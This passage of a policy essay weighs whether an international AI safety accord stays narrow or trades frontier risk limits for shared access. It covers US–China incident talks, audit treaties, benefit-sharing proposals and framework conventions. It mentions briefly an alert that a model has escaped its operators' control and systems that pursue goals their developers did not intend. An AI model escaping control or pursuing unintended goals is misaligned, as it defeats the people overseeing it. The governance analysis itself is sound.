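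Extra subjects, on this view, mostly bring in opponents. In the previous section's numerical example, rules on present harms drove the frontier state out of a package it would otherwise have accepted. In US–China diplomacy, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US proposal, made in September 2026, left out chip export controls. The dispute over chips continued, and a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xi Jinping nevertheless called that day for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks. Keeping the issues apart seems to have protected the talks, though they have not yet led to an agreement.

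The last part of the argument is that regimes grow over time. The GCSP article argues that states almost never start with comprehensive rules for a new technology. They begin with narrow, practical steps and build on them, as it says they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. A register of dangerous AI incidents could be one such step.

The article does not examine these cases, and other precedents support a different conclusion. The UN climate convention began with a broad subject and few firm obligations, and later protocols were meant to add more. Greminger's own examples of recent success are the UN cybercrime convention and what he calls a global ocean conservation treaty. If he meant the 2023 agreement on the high seas, it also covers sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources and building capacity in developing countries, so it is closer to a linked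 bargain than to a narrow one. There is good historical support for starting small, but that can mean starting with few obligations as easily as with few subjects.

### How far the convergence goes

In the GCSP article, Waslekar's team cites rules that governments and companies have already adopted as evidence that agreement is within reach.

| Element | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold near 10²⁶ | South Korea's AI Framework Act and its decree | National law |
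| | A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee | Standards guidance |
| | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
| Testing before release | EU AI Act | Regional law |
| | US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| | Framework of the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia | The laboratory's own policy |
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State laws |
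| | Framework of the Emirati company G42 | Company policy |

The examples resemble one another, which should make a common text easier to draft. But the laws among them each bind companies within one jurisdiction. None of the examples is a promise by one government to another, and those from the United States, whose consent matters most, are a draft, a voluntary scheme and the laws of two states. Founding Fuel also reports that Waslekar's own team sees AI governance becoming more multipolar and shaped by regional priorities, rather than converging on one model of regulation.

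In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. The GCSP article cited this as a sign that even the two frontier states were converging. But this was an easy promise for them to make, because it concerned third parties that both governments regard as enemies and did not limit what either could build.

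No such protocol appears to have followed by early December. The talks turned instead to how the two governments would warn each other. On 20 September Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit that week without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments did announce a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

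The announcements used different names for the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to "SI incidents", because Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council referred to AI incidents. They probably meant the same thing, but for an emergency channel to work, the two governments need to agree on what counts as an emergency.

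Progress in November was slow. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November the dialogue would cover how to assess models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and neither president announced a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No public account of the promised November exchange appears to have followed.

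This record partly supports the case for a narrow accord. Two rivals in a trade and technology dispute chose to discuss AI safety, and their topics of testing, human control and incidents were close to Waslekar's list. But six months after Bessent's statement, they had not publicly agreed on any limit, and even the incident channel was unfinished.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues show what binding obligations on frontier developers might look like. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty of 2025 would apply above a compute threshold set and revised by AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute and could add other measures.

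The treaty would include three audits. Public testers would audit the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could do the other two, one checking the developer's security and the other checking whether it manages risk properly and has a culture that puts safety first. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below a set level.

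The institutes would judge whether development had to pause, but national governments would have to enforce it. To detect secret training, cloud companies would identify their customers and report their compute use. Members would also track chip shipments, look for data centres by their energy consumption, and inspect sites.

Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and think it can be effective only if the United States and China both join. Unlike some other proposals, theirs would not let an international laboratory train models that nobody else may train.

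This treaty is as narrow in subject as the Compact, but its obligations are much deeper. A government that accepted the Compact's idea of testing at home might well refuse foreign inspections of a military data centre. The treaty's provisions also offer nothing to states without frontier developers. Scholefield and colleagues designed the treaty around catastrophic risk, but they doubted that fear of it would be enough. They conclude that an agreement may need incentives to work, and that benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising.

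### From a list of dangers to obligations

The two-key rule shows that governments can agree about a danger without agreeing on what to do about it. Almost no government disputes that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen. But the rule would require independent approval before the most dangerous models are released, and Trump's June order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order gives the US government up to 30 days of early access to models, but only if developers agree. The United States therefore accepts the danger and a form of testing, but not the obligation that would make the testing effective.

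Test results can also be disputed. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, says that a model that does well on a test of biological knowledge may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests trials in which non-experts attempt the task, because policymakers would find the results hard to dismiss. Without such evidence, two governments could disagree about whether the same score means a company has to stop work worth billions of dollars.

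Cyberattacks present another difficulty because governments want protection from them but also conduct them. A state that fears its rival's AI hackers may respond by building better ones, so a shared fear can speed up the race.

Advocates reasonably reply that early steps can change what governments are willing to accept. In the example of the racing states, a government that put the added risk at half a point would race, and one that put it at two points would not. Reports of real incidents could move the first government towards the second. Scholefield and colleagues similarly call incident reporting crucial, since people may respond only after they have seen concrete harm. This is the best argument for beginning with a modest accord, but it depends on rivals reporting honestly. An alert that a model has escaped its operators' control also reveals to a competitor where a company's security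 is weak. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust and accusations of AI theft remained obstacles.

### Pulling up the ladder

Outside states have a different objection. The leading companies trained powerful models when there were no international limits, and they gained money and expertise from them. Critics call adopting a limit now "pulling up the ladder", because it would apply to everyone but would restrict latecomers before they had the chance to do the same.

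A compute band as high as Waslekar's seems to answer the objection only temporarily. Hardly any outside state now trains models of that size, and a national programme with 5,000 chips of the kind described earlier would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, then after three years the capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which the same 5,000 chips could perform in ten weeks. If the accord kept its original number, the programme and anybody else with the chips could build the model without oversight. If the institutes lowered the number to keep covering the same capability, the programme would face audits that the first companies to build such a model had escaped.

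Few states had an institute that could take part in audit decisions. In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. None of these is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Foreign institutes could therefore decide both when an Indian or Brazilian developer needed an audit and whether it had passed. Researchers have suggested regional institutes to help states that lack their own, which would also give those states some say in these decisions.

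Advocates can point out that under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a latecomer whose model passed its audit could continue, and that the heaviest burden would at first fall on American and Chinese companies. The objection has more force against fixed caps. One proposal in their review, by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the lower limit of Waslekar's band. Unless companies withdrew the models they had already trained above the cap, they would keep a lead that nobody could lawfully close.

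Outside states are also exposed to the catastrophes, and an accord that prevented one would protect them whether or not they signed. This reply assumes that they rank the dangers as the frontier states do. Waslekar's team acknowledges that "the perception of risk varies depending on the level of AI development" and gives this as one reason some countries avoid the subject. A government that regards loss of control as remote will see the drawbacks of a limit more clearly than its benefits.

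Waslekar's team offers another answer, which they call demand-side governance. Importing countries can set safety conditions for any AI system sold in their markets, through certification, public procurement or insurance requirements. A company that wanted to sell in Brazil or South Africa would have to meet that country's conditions, even if neither country had developed a frontier model. Outside states could therefore shape safety rules without first becoming AI powers, but they would gain no right to train their own models and no help in paying for access to other people's.

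It also makes the accord harder to keep narrow. According to ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the Geneva launch, a panel there discussed how countries in the Global South could use procurement, market size and minerals to "bargain fair deals" as well as to keep out dangerous models. Stauffacher's proposal to put access in the same bargain was written for ICT4Peace. Governments that use their markets to bargain for better terms are linking safety to other issues, whatever the accord itself covers.

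## The case for one bargain that trades risk limits for access

Stauffacher wants governments to make that link openly and to agree on limits and access together in the UN Global Dialogue. In a paper that ICT4Peace published in July 2026, he takes his short list of extreme risks from Waslekar's team and warns against adding to it. He argues that agreeing to avoid a catastrophe does not hold back any country's development, and that limits based on what a system can do apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. He wants access settled at the same time because he expects most states to refuse even these limits if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping it for themselves.

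### Three layers and three routes to access

Stauffacher's design has three layers:

- the binding core on extreme risks, which applies only above a compute and capability threshold
- voluntary technical cooperation on testing methods, incident reports and model documentation, with countries recognising each other's safety assessments
- full national discretion over everything else

The UN Scientific Panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule, so the safety institutes of a few rich countries would not control revisions to it. The voluntary work could begin before any treaty, because incompatible rules already cost governments and companies money.

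He also separates three ambitions that people call "sovereign AI". A state may want control of its own data centres, a frontier model of its own, or its own rules on how people use AI. He thinks the wish for a home-grown frontier model is what weakens a government's willingness to accept outside limits. His routes to access are:

- adapting open models to national languages, legal systems, farming and health care, which he thinks would deliver most of the development value at a fraction of the cost
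- regional computing centres that several countries pay for together, as European states did for CERN, the particle physics laboratory
- open models such as Apertus, with development banks paying for them

Adaptation would steer states away from competing at the frontier, but regional centres might draw them into it. Stauffacher presents pooling as a way for poorer countries to afford a frontier training run, which the binding core would then cover.

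These routes do little for a country without electricity, internet connections and engineers. Stauffacher wants development banks to finance all three together, starting with the next funding round of the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. He also argues that a country with computing capacity at home or in its region would be less exposed to wars elsewhere. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused outages in banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

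The proposal's weak point is that it does not specify what a state would lose by refusing the limits. A government could reject the treaty and still use Apertus. In Maggi's terms, this is negotiation linkage without participation linkage. It could persuade the developing countries as a group to support a treaty, but it would give no single government a reason to sign. Stauffacher does expect outside states to doubt the offer, because many of them think the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's promise of peaceful technology fell short. He therefore says access has to be "real, funded, and early".

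### What frontier states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides what could be shared into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Any of these could be made conditional on a state's participation in a safety agreement, but some are much easier to take back than others.

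| | Who could pay | How it could depend on the accord | What members could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development resources** (compute, skills, data, training methods) | Groups of states, development banks, philanthropists, cloud companies | Only developers in member states could apply to a shared computing pool | Cloud computing, but not skills, data or methods already passed on |
| **Access to AI systems** | Companies through lower prices, governments through subsidies or export loans | Users in member states would get cheap accounts with conditions on use | Accounts and subsidies, but not downloaded models |
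| **Financial proceeds** | AI companies from profits, frontier states from taxes | A fund would pay only members that keep to the limits | Future payments |

#### Development resources

Compute is the most flexible development resource, because people can use it to train a model, adapt one or run an application. A provider can also raise, lower or withdraw a cloud allowance, and classify its customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

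Physical chips are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect when chips pass through third countries, but the controls provide neither ability. A safety accord that shipped chips to its members would lose most of its leverage over them once the chips arrived, and recipients might prefer chips for that reason.

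Countries also lose skills when researchers emigrate. According to Dennis and colleagues, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Paying for training abroad could therefore help companies in frontier states. Stauffacher proposes research grants that people can hold at institutions in their home countries, and regional centres with guaranteed compute.

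#### Access to AI systems

Price is an obstacle even where a service is available. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

Governments could pay the difference, though existing schemes are small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved nearly $8 million for AI purchases by poorer countries between January 2020 and September 2023. That would buy about 33,000 such subscriptions for one year.

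It can be hard to withdraw access from only the intended users. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a US licence requirement in June 2026 that restricted foreign nationals' use of one company's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model, and on 1 July international access to the more widely used model returned with tighter safeguards. If a treaty threatened to cut off a member that broke its terms, providers would need to be able to identify that member's users. Otherwise, the penalty would also fall on states that had complied.

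#### Financial proceeds

Money suits recipients with priorities other than AI, since they can spend it on clinics or power lines. Giving money also does not directly spread dangerous capabilities. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise a share of any profits above a very high threshold before they know whether they will earn them. Under another, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends, so payments would grow with the value of the industry.

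But company promises may not last. OpenAI at first limited investors' returns and intended any excess to go to its non-profit parent. By the end of 2024, according to press reports that Dennis and colleagues cite, it planned to drop the limit to attract investment.

### Treaty designs that build in the trade

Existing security agreements already make offers of this kind. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five of them in *Governing dual-use technologies* and found that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. This shows that the drafters thought the help was worth including, but not how many states joined because of it.

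Early draft AI treaties varied in how much they offered states in return for accepting limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. Article VII covers benefits in one sentence, in which each state "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on distributing them globally. It sets up no fund and gives no amount or deadline, so a rich state could contribute nothing for years without clearly breaking it. The limits would bind from the start, but outside states would have only a promise of further talks on benefits.

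Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. Its members would share the results. They expected scientific discoveries, perhaps medical ones, to come first, because the facility could begin with narrow systems built for specific scientific tasks. All members could share these discoveries, since giving information to one more country costs almost nothing. Members would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

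They leave aside whether states would accept such a monopoly, and they acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with secrecy. They would have many states join the ban but let only selected experts take part in the most advanced research. A developing country would therefore give up the right to train its own large models and rely on a laboratory that might not admit its scientists.

Later work kept the joint laboratory but gave it a different purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes joint development to "bridge powers", countries between the two leading AI powers, as a way to protect their sovereignty before they become more dependent on the leaders. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. The partners would share technology mainly with one another, so the poorest states would gain little.

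*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines the pieces into a fuller bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common standards, share its benefits, and keep high-risk capabilities from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash. A central body would write the standards, but national governments would apply them, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

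The plan depends on the chip supply chain. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of its value, which made exclusion a serious threat. He also warned that a successful independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined.

Later proposals of this kind have relied more on the threat than on the payments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. Members would have to track their chips and follow the safeguards of an international AI agency. For a state that can already buy such chips, joining only preserves the access it had, so the agreement resembles the harsher form of linkage that Tollison and Willett described.

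*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed using trade exclusion instead of payment. Under this scheme, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, and its members would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. The scheme needs no fund. The penalty grows with a country's exports, so it would put heavy pressure on a large manufacturing economy but very little on a poor country that exports little and uses little AI. The scheme therefore suits industrialised middle powers better than the least developed countries.

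Certification also needs a standard that different legal systems can meet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national rules differ widely. Some incident-reporting rules specify a recipient, a deadline and a penalty, while others do not, and some governments ban uses that others allow on conditions. A certifying body would have to decide whether such different laws gave equivalent protection, and a state that failed might see the decision as protectionism.

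*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), from Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", which makes the limits part of the offer rather than a concession countries make in return. It also sets out what developing countries need to have in place before they can use what they receive, which Chips for Peace leaves largely open.

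The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) then urged India to propose concrete mechanisms at its February 2026 summit. The idea still has supporters. In November, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries, and for AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

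### Whether sharing is needed, and whether anyone will pay

One of five difficulties that Dennis and colleagues raise with benefit sharing is that it may be redundant, because AI may spread through the market anyway. By January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly released models such as Meta's Llama 2, and prices were falling fast. The reply is that the market reaches poorer countries slowly and unevenly. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023.

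Duplicating what the market provides is a bigger problem for a treaty than for an aid programme, because no government will accept limits in return for something it can already buy. A treaty would have to offer something the market does not, such as a fixed low price or guaranteed service. The June 2026 interruption suggests that a guarantee of continued service has some value even in rich countries.

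Benefit sharing may also be intractable. It requires governments and companies to pay for other people's gains, and rich countries have a poor record of doing so. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. States would also have to agree on whether to divide the benefits equally, by population or by need, and on who would distribute them in countries with weak institutions.

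Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with cheap, low-risk measures, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming, while states discuss the harder questions. Some of these measures also benefit the states that pay for them, since export loans win customers for their companies. Members could not take back a fibre-optic cable if the recipient broke the limits, so providing one would do little to enforce them, but it could still work as a down payment. In the earlier numerical example, the developing country G doubted that the frontier state would deliver, but receiving half of the programme on signature was enough to make joining worthwhile.

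### Misuse, and drawing a laggard into the race

Sharing may increase the risks that the accord exists to reduce. More people with capable systems means more chances of misuse, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Dennis and colleagues reply that companies can keep a model on their own servers and let others use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Cloud providers can check workloads, and future chips might contain controls, though that technology needs much more research. But recipients would then work under foreign supervision, which many of them want to escape. If a state received chips or model weights instead, O'Keefe notes, it could leave the agreement and keep them.

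Another danger is that helping a laggard catch up with the leader can remove its reason for restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up.

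Sharing training methods can draw a lagging state into a race, as a simple example separate from their model shows. Suppose the state would gain 10 by winning, and racing takes resources worth 2. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, its expected gain is only 1, so it stays out. If the leader then shares training methods that raise the chance to 30 per cent, the expected gain rises to 3 and the state enters.

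Sharing can also keep a state out of the race, if the benefits stop when it starts racing. Suppose the leader offers the laggard 2 in money or cheap services on the condition that it does not race. Racing now costs the laggard 4, including the lost payment, so it needs more than a 40 per cent chance of winning, and at 30 per cent it stays out. If the leader paid the same 2 to any state that did not win, even if it had raced, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent and the laggard would race.

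The form and conditions of the benefit therefore matter more than the amount. Training methods and large amounts of unsupervised compute improve a state's chance of winning, while money and supervised use of finished models mostly do not, unless the state spends the money on its own frontier programme.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, reach a similar result with a formal model. In the model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because each side loses by ending it. But when technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain limits.

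A condition against racing is of little use if nobody can see who is racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rivals who can hold to a safe pace, but each learns only after a delay that the other has sped up. A cheater gains during the delay, and then the other side races too. Publishing the capabilities of companies' unreleased AI models would shorten the delay and make restraint easier to sustain. This supports attaching monitoring to any access programme, as Dennis and colleagues recommend. Monitoring does not guarantee restraint, though, because racing remains a stable outcome in the model whenever each side expects the other to race.

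In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. Access might therefore encourage unsafe development if it draws a new state into the race from behind, but it might make a state that is already racing more careful if it narrows that state's lag. The experiment was a simplified game, so it is only weak evidence about governments.

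The race objection applies to few countries. Better training methods would not give Kenya a realistic chance of overtaking the United States, so sharing them could increase misuse but would hardly start a race. The objection is stronger for China and for countries with serious frontier ambitions. Dennis and colleagues counted France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates in the latter group in early 2025. A bargain could offer these states money and finished services, and reserve help with training for states far from the frontier.

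### Strategic aims and coercion

Frontier states may not want to share what gives them an advantage. Dennis and colleagues expect the resistance to be strongest when AI matters most for national power, which is also when a safety accord would be most valuable. But they argue that sharing can win a frontier state markets and allies. *Sharing the AI Windfall* likewise argues that sharing can benefit the United States by widening the coalition for safe development and making the American lead more secure.

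Those outcomes can call for different recipients. A safety coalition needs the states to which dangerous development might otherwise move, while a government seeking an advantage will reward its friends. US chip policy shows the temptation to use access for advantage. When the Trump administration was replacing its predecessor's rule on chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips "to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". Such deals need not include any safety obligation.

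Outside states have more to fear from coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. It could also share generously at first, then threaten to stop once hospitals and ministries depended on its systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues for arrangements that do not rely too heavily on either the United States or China, but concedes that those two have the capabilities to share.

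One reply is to give recipients more control. O'Keefe wants them to lead in defining the benefits they would find attractive. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommends binding access rights, clauses that guarantee continuity, and infrastructure that several countries own or govern together. Joint ownership offers the firmest protection, because a foreign government cannot easily switch off a data centre it does not control.

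Continuity clauses, however, make enforcement harder, because an offer of access cannot deter a breach if the provider can never withdraw it. At the same time, recipients have little reason to rely on access that a provider can withdraw whenever it likes. A treaty could allow suspension only after a body outside the provider's control finds that a member broke the safety limits. Frontier states would then have to give up the freedom that the US government used in June 2026, when countries whose users lost access had no say in the decision.

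## The case for a narrow accord with separate development instruments

Under a single bargain, governments have to settle who pays, who may cut off whom and how to divide the proceeds before any limit on frontier AI takes effect. Supporters of parallel tracks would take those questions out of the safety accord. States would negotiate a short text on catastrophic risks as fast as they could agree on it, and separately negotiate a fund, a capacity programme or an access agreement. Disputes over inspections under the accord or contributions to the fund would then delay only the agreement concerned.

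The two instruments also need different members. Limits on frontier training need the United States, China and the few other states that host very large data centres. A development fund needs donors and recipients, and a donor such as Norway doesn't need its own frontier developer. In the model by Van Long and colleagues, separate treaties also cope better with large shocks.

Two unlinked agreements can fail where a package would succeed. In the earlier example with three states, the developing country G refused the safety accord and the frontier state F refused to pay for access when negotiators offered the two agreements separately. Much therefore depends on how tightly negotiators link them.

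### Four strengths of connection

With *no link*, states negotiate two instruments that don't affect each other legally or politically. If one stalls, the other goes ahead. A frontier state that stops paying into the fund keeps all the protection of the accord, and an outside state that breaks the limits keeps its grants. This arrangement is enough if the accord can work without the outside states, or if donors have their own reasons to pay, such as finding customers for their companies. But if another donor paid for G's access, G would gain its 4 and still refuse an accord that leaves it 2 worse off.

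Governments can add a *political understanding*, such as a joint declaration that they intend to finish both texts. Nobody can enforce it, but outside states have some leverage because signing a treaty does not bind them. G can sign the accord and wait to ratify it until the money arrives. If the fund stalls, G can keep waiting, while the states that already want the limits bring them into force among themselves. G loses most of its leverage once it ratifies, and a frontier state that then stops paying loses little except its reputation. With the payoffs in the example, G should ratify only if it thinks F is at least 50% likely to pay.

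*Conditional entry into force* links the accord to the development instrument in the treaty text. A clause could delay the accord's limits until the development instrument takes effect or, better, until its fund has received a stated sum, since the instrument could take effect before the fund has any money. But any state whose money or signature the fund needs can then hold up limits on frontier AI, which is the danger that led supporters to separate the two instruments. Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting a date on which the condition lapses, or by letting willing states apply the limits provisionally.

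Such a condition also secures only the first payment. If a donor stops paying in the third year, every party is still bound by the accord, and the donor keeps its protection. The condition also does not make any particular state join both treaties. Suppose that 60 developing countries are each in G's position, and that the accord takes effect once 40 of them ratify it. A country that ratified both treaties would gain 2, while one that ratified only the access agreement would gain at least 4. Each would therefore prefer to be among the 20 that stay out of the accord and avoid its limits.

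A *shared fund or secretariat* keeps the texts separate but has one body run both. The same staff would collect contributions, pay for programmes, and record which states report incidents and admit inspectors. They could begin training evaluators and financing computing centres even if the accord stalled, and could still administer the limits if the fund stalled, though they would then have nothing to offer new members. The fund could refuse to pay states outside the accord, suspend a member that breaks the limits, and publish the arrears of a donor that falls behind. Unlike an entry condition, these sanctions last as long as the payments do. But a dispute over the budget or board seats could stop inspections as well as grants. Paying the inspectors from compulsory contributions and the development staff from voluntary ones would help contain such a dispute.

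### A general treaty with separate protocols

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention, which would combine shared institutions with separate texts. A framework convention is a general treaty that states fill in later through further treaties, called protocols. It normally sets objectives, makes vague but binding commitments, and creates a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, where members negotiate the protocols. Each state decides separately whether to join each protocol, though most protocols are open only to members of the parent convention.

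An AI convention could begin with general duties on the risks of advanced systems, on present harms such as deepfakes, and on benefit sharing. Protocols would then add detail on matters such as safety and model evaluation. Villalobos and Maas think two rival treaties might appear without a common one. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with limits loose enough to preserve their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might agree on strong benefit-sharing duties and strict controls on risk. A shared parent treaty would also assure outside states a part in later negotiations.

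Agreements negotiated under framework conventions have often been slow to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol did so 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was an exception, entering into force about four months after its framework convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite international law scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that governments often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, in which case the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

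The proposed remedy is a hybrid treaty that is specific where states already agree and vague elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules on transport and left liability to a later protocol. An AI convention would prohibit some systems outright, with verification from the start. It would list protocols that members had to negotiate, possibly by fixed dates, and could make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

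The hybrid would save time only if states agree on the prohibitions. Villalobos and Maas suggest banning highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods or that might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The United States has since rejected even mandatory licensing of frontier models, so it seems very unlikely to accept such a ban. A duty to negotiate is also a weak obligation, since a government can attend every session without accepting a text. And a country could join a benefits protocol and skip the safety one. Drafters could prevent this by opening the benefits protocol only to states that join the safety protocol, but that would bring back much of the single bargain.

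*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) instead proposes one Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, including one on evaluating frontier models and one on access to computing power, data and skills. Camelli and de Mooij argue that governments made progress on climate, migration and health only after gathering scattered initiatives into a single framework with annexes. Health is an awkward precedent, because the Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines, which governments now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The proposal would also need another forum for the drafting because, as Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge, the UN Global Dialogue is a non-negotiating format and received no new money from the UN's regular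 budget.

### Trades inside an agreement and trades between agreements

If the accord needs states like G, parallel tracks depend on a trade between two agreements, and the main study of such trades is discouraging. McKibben and Western (2014), in *Levels of Linkage*, asked why EU governments so often adopt laws with no votes against when a majority would be enough. Political scientists usually credit logrolling, in which a government backs a proposal it dislikes in return for support on another. McKibben and Western thought the important trades took place inside each proposal.

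The EU's directive on trade in services illustrates this kind of bargain. Governments that wanted freer trade gave up the legal principle the draft was based on. In exchange, protectionist governments let the European Commission check national laws for obstacles to trade. Both concessions were in the same text, and no government voted against it.

To test the idea, McKibben and Western studied 70 EU proposals, of which 58 passed by consensus although the rules required it for only 25. For every pair of governments, they compared positions on each issue and how much each government cared about it. A proposal scored higher if governments that disagreed cared most about different issues, since they could then trade. To measure opportunities for logrolling, they counted how many other proposals ministers adopted in the same month, handled in related policy areas, or considered at the same meeting.

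A proposal with a fairly high score for internal trades was 2.5 times as likely to pass by consensus as one with a fairly low score. None of the three counts of other proposals had a clear effect. The study also drew on 146 interviews with negotiators from 25 of the 27 member states. When asked about trades between agreements, 77 per cent of interviewees volunteered that such trades were rare. Negotiators often used them to block proposals, as when Germany helped Britain to stop a directive on temporary workers in return for support on something else.

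McKibben and Western give three reasons why it is hard to trade concessions across separate agreements. First, governments vote on each agreement separately, so one that got what it wanted from the first can break its promise and oppose the second. Second, a different ministry handles each agreement, and an agriculture minister has little reason to accept a bad farm deal so that another ministry can gain elsewhere. Within one agreement, the same ministry can rank its own priorities. Third, negotiators have little confidence that favours will be returned. One negotiator compared political support to a currency that is "easily devalued".

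An AI settlement that put limits and a development fund on parallel tracks would face all of these problems. In a frontier state, the security ministry might want the limits while the finance ministry paid for the fund. Once the limits were in force, the finance ministry could cut the fund without losing anything it cared about.

The statistics are weaker evidence against parallel tracks than they seem, because the measures of logrolling only count the other proposals available, while the score for trades inside a proposal reflects what governments wanted. A month with two proposals might offer a better trade than a month with 20. McKibben and Western conclude only that they cannot tell whether trades between agreements make consensus more or less likely. They also concede that their interviewees may not have known about deals struck by more senior officials, or may have played them down.

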